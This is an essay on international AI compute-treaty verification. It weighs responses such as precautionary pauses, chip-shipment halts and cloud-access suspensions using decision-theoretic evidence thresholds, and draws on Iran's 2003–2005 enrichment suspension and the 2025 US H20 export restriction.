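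*A false public accusation* may be the least reversible of these measures, even though it shuts nothing down and the verifier can withdraw it in a sentence. By the time the verifier retracts it, customers may have left, allies may have imposed restrictions, and the inspected state may have stopped cooperating with inspectors. Some people will never hear the retraction. The International Law Commission notes that a monetary value for this kind of non-material injury to a state can only be highly approximate. The usual remedy is an acknowledgment of the wrong. In the *Saiga* case, the tribunal thought its own declaration that Guinea had acted wrongfully was enough to repair the violation of Saint Vincent's rights. A verifier can avoid much of the damage by first raising its suspicions privately, for instance in a permanent commission of experts from both sides, which arms control scholars have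 long recommended for ambiguous cases.

### Cost per day and damage left

None of these measures is completely reversible, and most become less so the longer they last. Dividing responses into reversible and irreversible ones therefore leaves out too much. It would be more informative to describe each measure by what it costs per day while it is in force and by the damage left after the verifier lifts it. If the alarm was false, the inspected state's total loss is:

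loss = (cost per day × days in force) + damage left

The daily harm stops when the measure ends, and the verifier can limit it by investigating quickly. The damage that remains afterward usually depends on how long the measure lasted.

For the data center, assume that an idle chip costs its owner $2 an hour in lost income. Switching off all 20,000 then costs $960,000 a day. After a one-day shutdown nearly all the customers return. After 60 days, suppose so many have left that a third of the chips stand idle for the following year. Suppose also that a new chip costs $25,000. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show how the measures differ:

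| Measure | Cost while in force | Damage left |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown lifted after 1 day | $0.96 million | close to zero |
| Shutdown lifted after 60 days | about $58 million | about $117 million |
| Burned fuses | $0.96 million a day until new chips arrive | $500 million for new chips |

The orders for the two shutdowns could be identical, yet after 60 days the remaining damage is twice what the site lost while it was off. The fuses do most of their damage in the first second, so a quick investigation would hardly help. An agreement should therefore set a time limit on any measure it classes as reversible. For example, a shutdown might qualify as reversible for ten days and then require the stronger evidence that the agreement demands for lasting harm.

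Some losses can't be measured in dollars. The loss from a pause in a close race is better expressed in days of lead, and the harm from leaked code or a false accusation may have no sensible unit. The inspected state will also have a reason to exaggerate its losses, and the verifier to play them down. It would be easier to agree on the estimates while the treaty is being negotiated, when neither government knows which of them will be under suspicion.

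## The argument for acting earlier when the step can be undone

Negotiators can work out how much suspicion should justify a measure by estimating how much it would harm an innocent state and how much harm it would prevent if the state were cheating. If a mistaken pause does little damage and a missed violation could do a great deal, the verifier should not wait until it is sure.

### Deriving the threshold

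Let p be the probability of a violation, given the evidence so far. C is the cost of acting against an innocent state, and B is the benefit of acting against a violator, both compared with doing nothing. A verifier that acts has a probability p of gaining B and a probability 1 − p of losing C. Acting is the better choice if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (C + B) > C, so the verifier should act if:

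p > C ÷ (C + B)

When C and B are equal, the threshold is 50%, the same as "more likely than not". When B is nine times as large as C, the threshold is 10%.

The rule comes from decision theory, which recommends the choice with the best expected consequences. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan applied it to juries, weighing the harm of convicting an innocent person against the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Ligertwood works through Kaplan's derivation in *The Uncertainty of Proof*. A jury that considers a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If it considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

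Judges face a problem closer to the verifier's when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the trial. They have to decide on an incomplete record, and wrongly granting or wrongly refusing the order can do serious harm. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, put the established test for these orders into the same algebra. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning should still get the order if refusing it would harm the plaintiff more than one and a half times as much as granting it would harm the defendant.

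The size of the stakes doesn't by itself affect the threshold. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) makes this point about criminal trials, where lawyers often justify a high standard of proof by the terrible harm of convicting the innocent. High stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and multiplying C and B by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. An argument based only on how serious it is to shut down a data center, or only on how dangerous advanced AI is, therefore leaves out half of the comparison.

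Kaplow finds this reasoning natural for decisions about what someone may do in future. Doctors reserve a risky and expensive treatment for patients who almost certainly need it, but they may recommend a cheap and harmless one to people who will probably never benefit. The main benefit of punishment, however, is deterrence, which depends on how a state expects the verifier to behave. A state that expects punishment is less likely to cheat, but one that fears mistaken punishment may also give up permitted work, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. A precautionary pause is mainly a decision about future conduct, while confiscation also punishes, much as withdrawing a drunk driver's license both penalizes the driver and keeps the driver off the road.

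### A pause and a confiscation in numbers

Suppose that a 30-day pause costs an innocent state 2 units of harm and prevents 18 units if the state is cheating. Confiscating the site's chips costs an innocent state 60 units and prevents 20, slightly more than the pause does, because the violator cannot simply resume. The units are invented, and they leave out deterrence. The thresholds are:

- Pause instead of doing nothing: 2 ÷ (2 + 18) = 10%
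- Confiscation instead of doing nothing: 60 ÷ (60 + 20) = 75%

A verifier that can only confiscate or do nothing should confiscate when the probability of a violation is above 75%. If it can also order a pause, it should compare confiscation with the pause. Confiscation prevents only 2 more units of harm than the pause if the state is a violator, but causes 58 more if the state is innocent. The option of a reversible pause therefore raises the threshold for irreversible confiscation to 58 ÷ (58 + 2), or about 97%.

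The table shows the difference for the data center with the unexplained power readings. It lists the expected net benefit at each stage of the evidence, with doing nothing set at zero.

| Evidence so far | Probability of violation | Pause | Confiscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 2% | −1.6 | −58.4 |
| Power mismatch | 25% | 3.0 | −40.0 |
| Mismatch and whistleblower report | 77% | 13.4 | 1.6 |
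| Mismatch, report and refused inspection | 97% | 17.4 | 17.6 |

At 77% confidence, confiscation is barely better than doing nothing, and the pause is far better than either. Even at 97%, the pause and confiscation are almost equally good.

These figures apply only if the verifier learns nothing during the pause. If an investigation instead settles the question within the 30 days and the chips are still there, the verifier can confiscate a violator's chips and prevent the full 20 units of harm, while an innocent state loses 2 units instead of 60. In that case, immediate confiscation is the better choice only if the verifier is already certain.

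Economists call this advantage quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the idea for decisions about natural resources in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could turn into farmland, and whose value is not yet known. If the government waits and the forest proves valuable, keeping it yields 320 units in total, while clearing it then yields 140. If the forest proves ordinary, keeping it yields only 60, and the government can still clear it and get 140. A government that clears the forest at once can't choose between the two after learning the forest's value.

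The forest stays as it is while the government waits, but a forbidden training run continues until the model is finished, so this reasoning does not support delaying all action until there is proof. The OECD describes a similar complication in climate policy, where a government cannot recover what it spends on controlling emissions but may not be able to reverse the warming either. A pause is attractive because the inspected state keeps its chips and the suspected run does not finish, which delays both irreversible outcomes.

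### How long suspicion can support a pause

A pause becomes more burdensome the longer it lasts. Suppose C grows by 2 units every 30 days while B stays at 18, and the verifier gets this benefit only if the pause lasts until the investigation is complete.

| Length of pause | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 | 10% |
| 60 days | 4 | 18% |
| 90 days | 6 | 25% |
| 120 days | 8 | 31% |

A suspicion of 25%, like the one raised by the power mismatch, thus justifies a pause of at most 90 days. If the investigation would take longer, the verifier needs either stronger evidence before the pause starts or a less costly measure. The limit would be shorter if the cost grew faster over time, for example because customers began leaving for good in the second month. If the cost doubled every 30 days, a suspicion of 25% would justify a pause of 60 days but not 90.

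The verifier should set the limit at the beginning. On day 90 the first 6 units are already lost, so another 30 days seem to add a loss of only 2 units for a possible benefit of 18. By that calculation, a suspicion of 10% is always enough to justify another month, and the verifier could repeat the argument indefinitely.

These numbers all depend on five premises. A wrongful pause must do less harm than a wrongful punishment, and waiting must be dangerous. The pause must also stop the violation, the time gained must produce better evidence, and the pause must end if the suspicion fades.

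### What a mistaken pause costs

Posner's case shows how much damage a temporary order might do. Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, was already in financial trouble when it tried to drop its exclusive American distributor in June 1985. In July a judge ordered it to keep honoring the contract until the trial. Two months later the company filed for bankruptcy. Posner doubted that the order was to blame, since the company had never asked the judge to lift it, but he accepted that judges should consider the harm from any order that may push a company into bankruptcy.

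The court required the distributor to post a $5 million bond, from which Hospital Products could claim compensation if the order turned out to be wrong. States that request a pause could make a similar deposit, which would also discourage them from requesting one lightly. The protection is incomplete, because the company must still prove its losses and the money may arrive too late to save it. Money is also a poor substitute for a lost lead, so in a close race C could be far above 2, and a pause might need nearly as much evidence as a punishment.

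Pauses would also be more frequent than punishments, so the small harms they do could add up. At the invented rates used earlier for 800 site checks a year, pausing on every power mismatch would produce about 39 wrongful pauses. Together they would do 78 units of harm, more than one wrongful confiscation would. The policy would still be worthwhile, because it would also interrupt about 13 violations, preventing 234 units of harm. But if only one check in a thousand coincided with a violation, a mismatch would raise the probability to less than 2%, well below the 10% needed. An agreement that named the mismatch itself as the trigger would still require pauses at innocent sites. Negotiators who prefer indicators to probabilities should therefore revise those indicators as they learn how common violations are.

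### How dangerous it is to wait

B is large only if a violation would do serious harm before the verifier could prove it. Exceeding a training limit may not be harmful in itself. Baker and colleagues caution that a verifier can be certain a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations and still not know whether that limit addresses the danger. If a run slightly above the limit would produce an unremarkable model, a pause might prevent only 2 units of harm instead of 18, and the threshold would rise from 10% to 50%.

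The breakout time also matters. The data center would need about 58 days to exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP but about 19 months to exceed 10^27. If the investigation takes two months, the verifier can leave the site running under the looser limit and order a pause later if it still needs one. Under the stricter limit, the run could be complete before the investigation ends.

It is harder to judge how much an AI lead is worth. Daley considers an agreement most plausible when neither government can be sure that a temporary lead would last, but accepts that a large enough lead might prove decisive. If so, missing a violation would be disastrous, but a wrongful pause could be too, because it might give the other side the decisive lead. B and C would both rise, and the threshold might hardly change. The danger of waiting justifies a low threshold only if the pause would harm an innocent state much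 less than the violation would harm everyone else. Holding both states to the same training limit would help reduce the harm from a wrongful pause.

### Violations that a pause cannot reach

Baker and colleagues note that a precautionary pause would assure the verifier that no violation is under way on declared computing clusters. The pause would not stop a run at a secret site, because a verifier can switch off only the sites it knows about.

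Reducing B in the formula accounts for this. If the suspected violation is equally likely to be at a declared or a hidden site, the expected benefit of pausing the declared sites falls from 18 to 9, and the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%. If the chance that it is at a declared site is only one in ten, the benefit falls to 1.8 and the threshold rises to about 53%.

Whether a pause makes sense therefore depends on what the evidence is about. A power mismatch points to a particular building, and turning off that building's chips should stop whatever is causing it. A tip about a secret cluster calls for a search. Baker and colleagues list people who might know about an undeclared site, including construction workers, maintenance and security staff, and employees of chip or power suppliers. Interviewing them costs far less than pausing all of the country's declared data centers. A government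 could still argue for such a pause as a way to force the inspected state to cooperate, but the harm it prevented would then depend on whether the state gave in.

### Whether the time gained yields better evidence

According to the OECD, waiting is useful only if the uncertainty can be resolved. Baker and colleagues argue that intensive checks of a suspicious site will make the case less ambiguous, whether or not they find clearer evidence of a violation.

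In the earlier example, a thorough investigation that found nothing after a power mismatch lowered the probability of a violation from 25% to 9%. That is just below the threshold for a 30-day pause, so the chips should be turned back on. If the same investigation found further signs of a violation, the probability would rise to about 82%, which is enough to continue the pause but not to confiscate the chips. A superficial investigation that found nothing would leave the probability almost unchanged, so the pause would continue, and repeating the investigation would do little to end it.

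The pause can also change what the verifier can learn. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the decision maker did. That assumption doesn't hold for data centers, because switched-off chips produce no new power readings or network traffic for the verifier to examine. An angry operator may also stop cooperating. On the other hand, a pause can prevent the operator from running programs that overwrite logs or alter stored models. A pause would help most if inspectors copied the logs and sealed the storage before the power went off.

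### Iran's enrichment suspension, 2003–2005

The closest historical test comes from Iran, which suspended much of its uranium enrichment while inspectors investigated its nuclear program. Enrichment increases the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors use uranium with a low share of that isotope and bombs need a high share, so the same centrifuges can produce material for either. Unlike the pauses proposed for AI, the suspension was voluntary, though Iran agreed to it under diplomatic pressure.

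Iran had reason to expect suspicion. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) describes how, between February and October 2003, Iran kept inspectors out of a centrifuge workshop, refused to let them take samples there, and renovated part of the building to prevent them from detecting nuclear material. On 21 October 2003, Iran sent the agency what it called a full picture of its program. In November, it shut down a newly installed cascade of 164 linked centrifuges at its pilot plant in Natanz. Inspectors found the cascade still idle on 11 October 2004.

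Iran's suspension had gaps. In March 2004 Iran began testing the plant at Isfahan that converts uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use, and by June it had made 40 to 45 kilograms of the gas. In August it began a larger test with 37 tonnes of concentrate. The IAEA's board complained in September that the suspension fell well short of what the agency had understood it to cover, and that Iran had since reversed parts of it. A pause on AI training could leave similar gaps, because researchers could spend the time improving their code and preparing data, and resume from a stronger position.

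Britain, France and Germany then negotiated a broader suspension with Iran. Kerr's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program* reports that Iran announced it on 14 November 2004 and that the agency's director general confirmed it to the board on 25 November. The suspension held for about eight months. On 1 August 2005 Iran gave notice that it would restart conversion. A board resolution (IAEA, 2005) records that the conversion plant began processing concentrate on 8 August and that Iran removed the agency's seals two days later. Enrichment remained suspended, and the director general told the board that the suspension was intact apart from conversion (ElBaradei, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*).

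A second report of the same name, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), describes what inspectors learned in those 21 months. Some of the evidence supported Iran. Inspectors had found particles of highly enriched uranium that did not match any material Iran had declared. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. In May 2005 another country gave the agency parts for comparison, and by August laboratory tests tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles.

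Other evidence went against Iran's account. Iran had said that its plutonium experiments ended in 1993, but samples taken in September 2004 confirmed that some of the plutonium seemed more recent. In April 2005 Iran told inspectors that it had purified plutonium in 1995 and again in 1998, and it later argued that this work was separate from the original research. Shipping papers showed that centrifuge parts began arriving in January 1994, months before Iran said it first met the suppliers.

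Iran said it had received designs for a more advanced centrifuge around 1995 and had done nothing with them until 2002. Inspectors remained unconvinced, partly because the engineer who supposedly first saw the drawings in 2002 had modified the design soon afterwards. Dawn's *Questions about Iran N-plan remain* quotes the agency's conclusion in September 2005 that, after two and a half years of intensive inspections, it could not yet clarify some important issues. The board formally found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September, according to Langenbach, nearly two years after the cascade had stopped and only after Iran had restarted conversion.

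So the time did yield better evidence, some of it against Iran and some in its favor, but the suspension was only partly responsible. Iran made its main disclosure before the cascade shut down, and another country supplied the parts that helped explain the uranium particles. The suspension mainly helped by limiting Iran's progress while the inspectors worked.

The timescale is less encouraging for AI. At the invented rate of 2 units every 30 days, a 21-month pause would add up to 42 units and require a suspicion of 70%. Digital evidence may also be easier to destroy, because an operator can delete a log in seconds, while inspectors can find uranium particles years after an experiment. Still, an AI verifier can rerun logged work in less time than it takes to trace the history of a smuggled centrifuge part, but it would need inspectors, equipment and the right of access in place before the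 alarm.

### Whether the pause would end

By Iran's account, the demands kept growing during the suspension. In a note that the IAEA (2005) circulated on 1 August, Iran complained of "broken promises and expanded requests". It had extended the suspension to centrifuge assembly and component manufacturing in return for a European commitment in February 2004 to seek recognition of its efforts. It said that the Europeans kept this commitment only after it agreed, in November, to stop conversion as well.

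On conversion, however, inspectors had by that November confirmed enough of Iran's statements about its past work to treat the rest as routine. The European governments still had a reason to include conversion, but it was now their worry about what Iran might do with the material rather than the suspicion that had started the investigation. Arms Control Today reports that the restart strengthened European and American suspicions that Iran wanted material for weapons, since Iran had no short-term need for the gas.

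A rival in an AI race would have an even more direct interest in prolonging a pause. This possibility raises C from the start. Suppose nine in ten wrongful pauses end after 30 days, but the tenth lasts 720 days and costs 48 units. The average cost is then 6.6 units, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 27%. A power mismatch, which produces a suspicion of 25%, would no longer justify a pause. Retaliation by the inspected state would raise the threshold further.

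Negotiators can deal with much of this by making the pause expire on a fixed date unless the verifier presents new evidence. The inspected state would then not have to prove its innocence to get its data center back. But an expiry date gives a guilty state a reason to stall until it passes, so the agreement would have to count obstruction as grounds for an extension.

### Proof before any response

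Some governments may reject this calculation and insist on proof before any response, even a temporary one. They can cite Kaplow, who thinks a very high threshold may be best when a government could use the law against its political opponents. Such a government can concentrate its resources on a few targets and may fabricate evidence. Under an AI agreement between rivals, every inspected state has political opponents on the other side. If a planted whistleblower and a doubtful meter reading were enough to stop a competitor's largest training run, somebody would eventually try it.

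Another objection is one of principle. Ligertwood argues that in criminal law the standard of proof is not supposed to depend on the consequences of the verdict. A jury might be trying an unemployed man with a criminal record for one of a series of burglaries. Acquitting him would do great harm if he committed all of them, and the jurors may think that prison would do him little harm if he is innocent. Kaplan's formula would then permit a conviction on slight evidence, which the law has never allowed. Similarly, a verifier that placed little value on a small country's AI industry could set C close to zero and pause the industry on a rumor. A fixed requirement of proof protects weak and unpopular states as well as powerful ones, and could make states more willing to join.

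A high threshold may improve enforcement too. Kaplow suggests that officials who care about their success rate would drop weak cases and investigate the others more carefully, which would spare more innocent people. But if a higher threshold weakened deterrence enough, violations and investigations would increase, and more innocent people could be penalized by mistake.

The main weakness of requiring proof first is that violations can continue while the verifier waits for it. Suppose that in the earlier example of 800 site checks, the verifier orders a pause only when it has both a power mismatch and a whistleblower report, which is still well short of proof. Compared with pausing on the mismatch alone, this policy would interrupt about 4 violations instead of 13 and order about 1 wrongful pause instead of 39. Its net benefit would be about 70 units a year instead of 156. The stricter policy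 is better only if each wrongful pause does more than about 4.3 units of harm, which at the assumed rate means lasting more than about 64 days. Requiring proof first is therefore the better policy if pauses tend to drag on or if rivals can easily manufacture evidence. It is also sensible when the breakout time is much longer than an investigation. If pauses are short and the forbidden run needs only weeks, it lets too many violations continue.

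### Political judgment in each case

Other critics would object that nobody can measure the harm of an unfinished AI model or the value of a month's lead, and that governments will choose estimates that suit them. Daley observes that the inspection numbers in the 1963 test-ban talks were political judgments. These critics would say that a formula only makes such a judgment look like arithmetic, and that leaders should instead assess each case using everything they know about the other government, the state of relations and the wider crisis.

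Lawyers have made the same complaint for decades. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe argues that the usefulness of mathematical methods in legal proof has been greatly exaggerated and that these methods conflict with other important values. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls the attempt to apply Posner's methods to court procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner meant the formula to show judges what they had to weigh, not to serve as a new legal standard, and he accepted that they usually could not put numbers on it.

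Iran's case shows why discretion can be useful. According to Kerr, the United States insisted in November 2004 that Iran's past violations obliged the IAEA's board to refer it to the UN Security Council. The board decided not to, because Iran had just suspended enrichment. A rule that made referral automatic might have ended the suspension in its first month. Discretion is also harder to exploit than a published trigger, because a cheat can stay just below the trigger.

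Discretion has drawbacks that matter more for AI. It takes time, and a government that is still consulting its allies after 58 days has in effect decided to do nothing. The inspected state cannot predict what will provoke a response, so the prospect of one deters it less. Officials would also have to estimate the harm in the middle of a dispute, when each side already knows which answer it wants. Estimates made while negotiating the agreement would be just as uncertain but less biased. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* raises a related concern about Kaplan's approach, that repeated use of a decision procedure can affect the whole system. That favors using the formula to write the rules rather than to argue about each alarm.

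Uncertainty in the estimates also matters less in some cases than in others. Suppose the true values of C and B for a 30-day pause could each be half or double the assumed ones. The threshold could then be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A site with no suspicious signals, at 2%, falls below that range, and a site with both a power mismatch and a whistleblower report, at 77%, falls far above it, so negotiators could settle those cases in advance even if they disagreed about C and B. A site with only the mismatch, at 25%, falls inside the range, so the decision to pause would depend on whose estimates the verifier used.

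## Halting chip shipments and pausing cloud access

Chip makers can stop shipping to the inspected state, and cloud companies can stop serving customers from that state. Both measures are easier to start than a shutdown of the state's own data centers because they require only the suppliers' cooperation. But neither affects the chips the state already owns, which are the problem in the data center example.

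### How a shipment halt works

A government orders the halt and companies carry it out. In the United States, the order comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS usually stops an export by requiring a license and then refusing it or leaving the application unanswered. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also stop chips made abroad with American technology, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that for advanced computing the rule still applies to destinations worldwide.

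A halt can begin within days. BIS can impose a license requirement by writing to a single company, and the general rule it issued in November 2026 took effect on the day of publication, with a conditional 30-day exception for goods already in transit. If one supplier's halt were not enough, a coalition could act further up the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, in the worst case, governments could stop the production of new AI chips, because so few plants can make them.

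Halting shipments does not stop chips that have already arrived. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply any company with a headquarters or parent in China, even if the company itself is in another country. But BIS did not require genuine data center operators to stop using or servicing the chips they had, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that attributes a stock of 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China, enough to fill more than 50 data centers of 20,000 chips each, though many of the chips are probably weaker than an H100.

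Suppose the data center with the unexplained power readings expects to receive 2,000 more H100-equivalents, a tenth of its present size, every 30 days. Suppose also that the verifier happens to order the halt on the day the forbidden run begins. The table shows when the site would reach each limit, assuming the same chip speed as before.

| Training limit | Deliveries continue | Deliveries halted | Time gained |
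|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 14 hours | 14 hours | none |
| 10^26 FLOP | 55 days | 58 days | less than 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 12 months | about 19 months | about 7 months |

The halt is nearly useless for the 10^26 limit. Even if the site had been due to double in size on day 30, the halt would gain only two weeks. Under the loosest limit, it would gain more than half a year, because most of the computation would have come from chips that had not yet arrived.

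A halt can require more evidence than a harsher measure if it prevents little harm. Receiving 2,000 chips a month late costs an innocent operator about $2.9 million at $2 per chip-hour, a tenth of what it would lose if the whole site were off for that month. On the scale where the 30-day pause does 2 units of harm to an innocent state, the halt would do 0.2. But the evidence threshold also depends on how much harm the halt prevents. If it delays a violator by three days, and that prevents only 0.2 units of harm, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 50%, five times the threshold for the pause.

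A halt makes more sense as a response to a suspected build-up than to a suspected training run. If a verifier finds that a state has been diverting chips from declared sites, for example, further deliveries would enlarge the hidden cluster. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would presume approval for chip sales between parties but not for sales of chip-making equipment. The reason is that chips last only a few years, whereas a factory could supply a state for many years after it had left the treaty. Suppliers should therefore be quicker to halt deliveries of equipment than of chips, because a mistaken delivery of equipment is harder to correct.

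Shipment halts can also be used mainly against China. Washington can block chips bound for China, but blocking chips bound for American data centers would require Taiwan to refuse its most important protector and Nvidia to stop supplying its own country. China can withhold other exports, notably rare earths, but has no comparable control over chips. A treaty that made a shipment halt the standard first response would therefore expose China to it far more than the United States.

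Officials can lift a halt by granting the licenses or suspending the rule. In September 2025, for example, the US issued a rule amending several parts of its export regulations, then suspended those amendments from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The rule was not repealed, so its restrictions would return when the suspension ended unless officials acted again. Under an AI agreement, a halt based on partial evidence would instead need to expire automatically, as a pause would, unless officials extended it.

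Resuming deliveries still takes longer than signing the order to resume them. If the manufacturer has given the buyer's place in the queue to another customer, which is easy to do when chips are scarce, it can't ship immediately.

### The H20 restriction of 2025

The United States tried this kind of halt in 2025, though outside any AI agreement. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China, making it slow enough to comply with earlier export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip would need an export license, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

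The public evidence for that risk was partial. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Fidelity quotes, wrote that the technology company Tencent had put H20s into a data center where it trained a large model, and that this very probably violated the existing limits on supercomputers. It also considered the supercomputer that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used for its V3 model a likely breach. A verifier might judge a violation "more likely than not", at least for Tencent. But the response covered every Chinese buyer of the chip, including those nobody suspected.

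Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion charge for H20 stock and related commitments. The eventual charge was about $4.5 billion because the company could reuse some materials. It recorded this loss within weeks of the order, well before anyone knew how long the halt would last.

The halt was over by late summer. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses. The condition, which emerged in August, was that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of certain AI chips, including the H20 and AMD's MI308 (RANE, 2025). President Trump had first asked for 20%, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). The government let sales resume because of this deal, and it published no finding on the suspicion about Tencent and DeepSeek that had led to the halt.

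By then, the Chinese government did not want companies to buy the chips. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors, hidden functions that would let an outsider track or disable the chip. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September the regulator again told them not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

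Washington then approved sales of the H200, a much more capable chip, in December 2025. A January 2026 rule introduced case-by-case review for some advanced chips and kept a presumption of denial for others (Federal Register, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official who opposed the H200 sales, estimated that they would triple the computing power China added in the following year. According to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, Chinese companies still had not completed the purchases in May 2026, on guidance from Beijing.

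In November 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-center computing to China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia can afford to go without those sales, since the results it published the same day show quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the figure of a year earlier.

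### What lasted after the restriction ended

The H20 restriction was reversible in the simplest sense, since the government withdrew it after about four months and no chips were damaged. But trade did not return to its previous level, and more than a year later Nvidia was planning for no such sales.

It is harder to say how much of this the restriction caused. China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years and might have discouraged purchases anyway. Its regulator objected to possible back doors, partly because members of the US Congress had proposed that exported chips report their location. The way the US reversed the restriction may also have mattered. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found the remarks insulting.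 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes Beijing as deliberately giving up US chips to become self-reliant. The halt was probably one cause among several, but it gave supporters of self-reliance a very good example.

The reversibility test covers only effects on the inspected state, but much of the lasting damage fell on the supplier, which lost both its stock and its market. Chinese companies lost some months of deliveries, and some would surely have bought more chips afterward if their government had let them. The United States also lost leverage, since it cannot usefully threaten to stop sales that are not taking place. If an agreement came into force tomorrow and the verifier ordered a halt in legal shipments to China, very few shipments would be affected.

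The H20 case is a limited guide to how a halt under an agreement would work. Washington imposed that restriction alone, with no time limit, and never specified what evidence would end it. A halt under an agreement that China had signed might provoke less distrust, especially if it expired after 30 days and applied only to the suspected site. But even a fair halt would remind the buyer that it depends on a foreign supplier. The first halt is therefore likely to be the most effective, and a verifier that uses it on a weak suspicion may lack an effective halt when it later has better evidence.

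### How a cloud pause works

Pausing cloud access stops computation that is already running. The chips are in the provider's building, so the provider can suspend an account and any training run on it in minutes. The customer keeps the chips it owns and anything it has already copied elsewhere. The saved files of an interrupted run normally stay in the provider's storage, and the provider can hold them until the investigation ends.

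The effect of a cloud pause depends on how much of the suspicious work runs on rented chips. Suppose a state runs the forbidden training on 20,000 chips, half of them its own and half rented abroad, and the provider pauses the rented half on day 20. If the run can continue on the remaining chips, it will reach 10^26 FLOP on about day 96 instead of day 58. The pause would stop the run on day 20 if all the chips were rented, and would have no effect if none were, as at the data center in the original example.

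Either a government or the provider can order a pause in cloud access, but until recently the US government had little authority to do so through export controls. BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. American rules could therefore stop a Chinese company from buying a chip but not from using the same chip in a Malaysian data center, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centers in third countries.

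The new rule still controls chip exports. Exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster gives the cutoff as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cutoff is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, a customer just below the cutoff would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, but only 15 days to perform 10^24. The cutoff is therefore low enough for a loose training limit of 10^26 operations, but much too high for MIRI's limit of 10^24.

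Customers might also spread their work across unlinked data centers, since the rule only counts linked ones together. A company renting just under the cutoff at each of 27 unlinked sites could use about 20,000 H100s. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, though this will get easier as engineers get better at splitting runs.

Data centers that were providing this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule was published have 90 days to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". A 58-day run could start and finish within that period. The delay is reasonable for a trade rule because it gives innocent customers time to adjust, but an AI agreement would need separate emergency powers to pause existing services immediately.

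### Knowing who the customer is

A cloud provider can only pause the right account if it knows who uses that account. Banks have long had to identify their clients under "know your customer" rules, and cloud companies could do the same. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two would require computing providers to run such checks. Only one, MIRI's, would restrict cloud access for states outside the agreement. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would at first let outsiders rent chips in member states, on the grounds that monitors would already be watching those chips, and would leave a ban as a later option.

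A customer's name and credit card number are not enough to identify the final user. A Chinese developer can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore, which rents from a local company, which rents from an American one, and each supplier sees only its immediate customer. The November rule depends on what the exporter knows about the final user and that user's ultimate parent, so a long enough chain of resellers can leave everyone in it genuinely unaware of who they are.

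The case of the Singapore company Megaspeed shows that authorities can act slowly even when they have a suspect. US officials were investigating whether it supplied American computing to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it waited months to put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026, after the reports had become a scandal. If the reports are accurate, a supplier with a large commercial interest helped to delay a measure against its own customer. The same could happen under an agreement that leaves halts and pauses to suppliers, so the decision should go to someone who does not lose the sale.

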